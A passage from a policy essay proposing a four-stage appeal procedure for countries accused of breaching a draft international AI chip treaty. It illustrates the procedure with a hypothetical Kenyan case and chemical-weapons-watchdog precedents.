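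Under the draft, the executive council would decide whether this was a violation. It could require Kenya to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions. Kenya would have no vote, and the draft provides no appeal. The Chemical Weapons Convention at least encourages members to take suitable disputes to the International Court of Justice, but a case there can last for years.

A faster appeal could have four stages.

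1. **Reply.** Kenya gets five days to respond, and the inspectorate publishes the response with the finding.
2. **Second team.** Different inspectors get 14 days to repeat the analysis from sealed copies of the data, without knowing the first team's total.
3. **Independent panel.** Three experts, drawn by lot from a list that all members have elected, get 21 days to settle what remains in dispute. They may read secret evidence, and none may come from the accused or accusing country.
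4. **Published dissent.** Any panel member who disagrees explains why in public, leaving out protected secrets.

The right of reply is the easiest of these rights to grant and does the least on its own. In December 2025, Iran used its right of reply at the OPCW to answer an American statement about its election to the executive council (Iran, 2025). The reply put Iran's position on the record but did not oblige anyone to examine it.

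In the Nairobi case, the second team could confirm both the total and the power cut. The panel would then have to decide whether repeated work counts towards the limit, which depends on the treaty's meaning rather than on the logs. If it split two to one, the dissent would help other universities see how uncertain the rule was. Dissents would also reveal any regular split between panel members friendly to the United States and those friendly to China.

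The whole procedure would take 40 days, long enough for a guilty company to benefit from the delay. The inspectorate should therefore publish the original finding immediately, marked as under appeal, and monitor the chips in the meantime. Penalties that are hard to undo, such as destroying hardware, should wait for the panel. The inspectorate should also fund a technical adviser for any country that cannot afford one, since the United States could bring dozens of specialists to an appeal while Kenya could bring perhaps two.

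Accusers also need the right to appeal. If the inspectorate visited the site in Texas and closed the case as inconclusive, Kenya should be able to request a second team on the same terms as the United States could after an adverse finding. Otherwise, the procedure would correct false accusations but not reports that someone had softened.

A country that has lost its appeal also needs a way to get its penalty lifted once it complies. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021 and restored them only in July 2026, citing a significant change in circumstances, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). By then Syria had a new government. An AI treaty could require the panel to review every penalty after six months, so a country that had handed over its hidden chips would not have to wait for its opponents to raise the matter.
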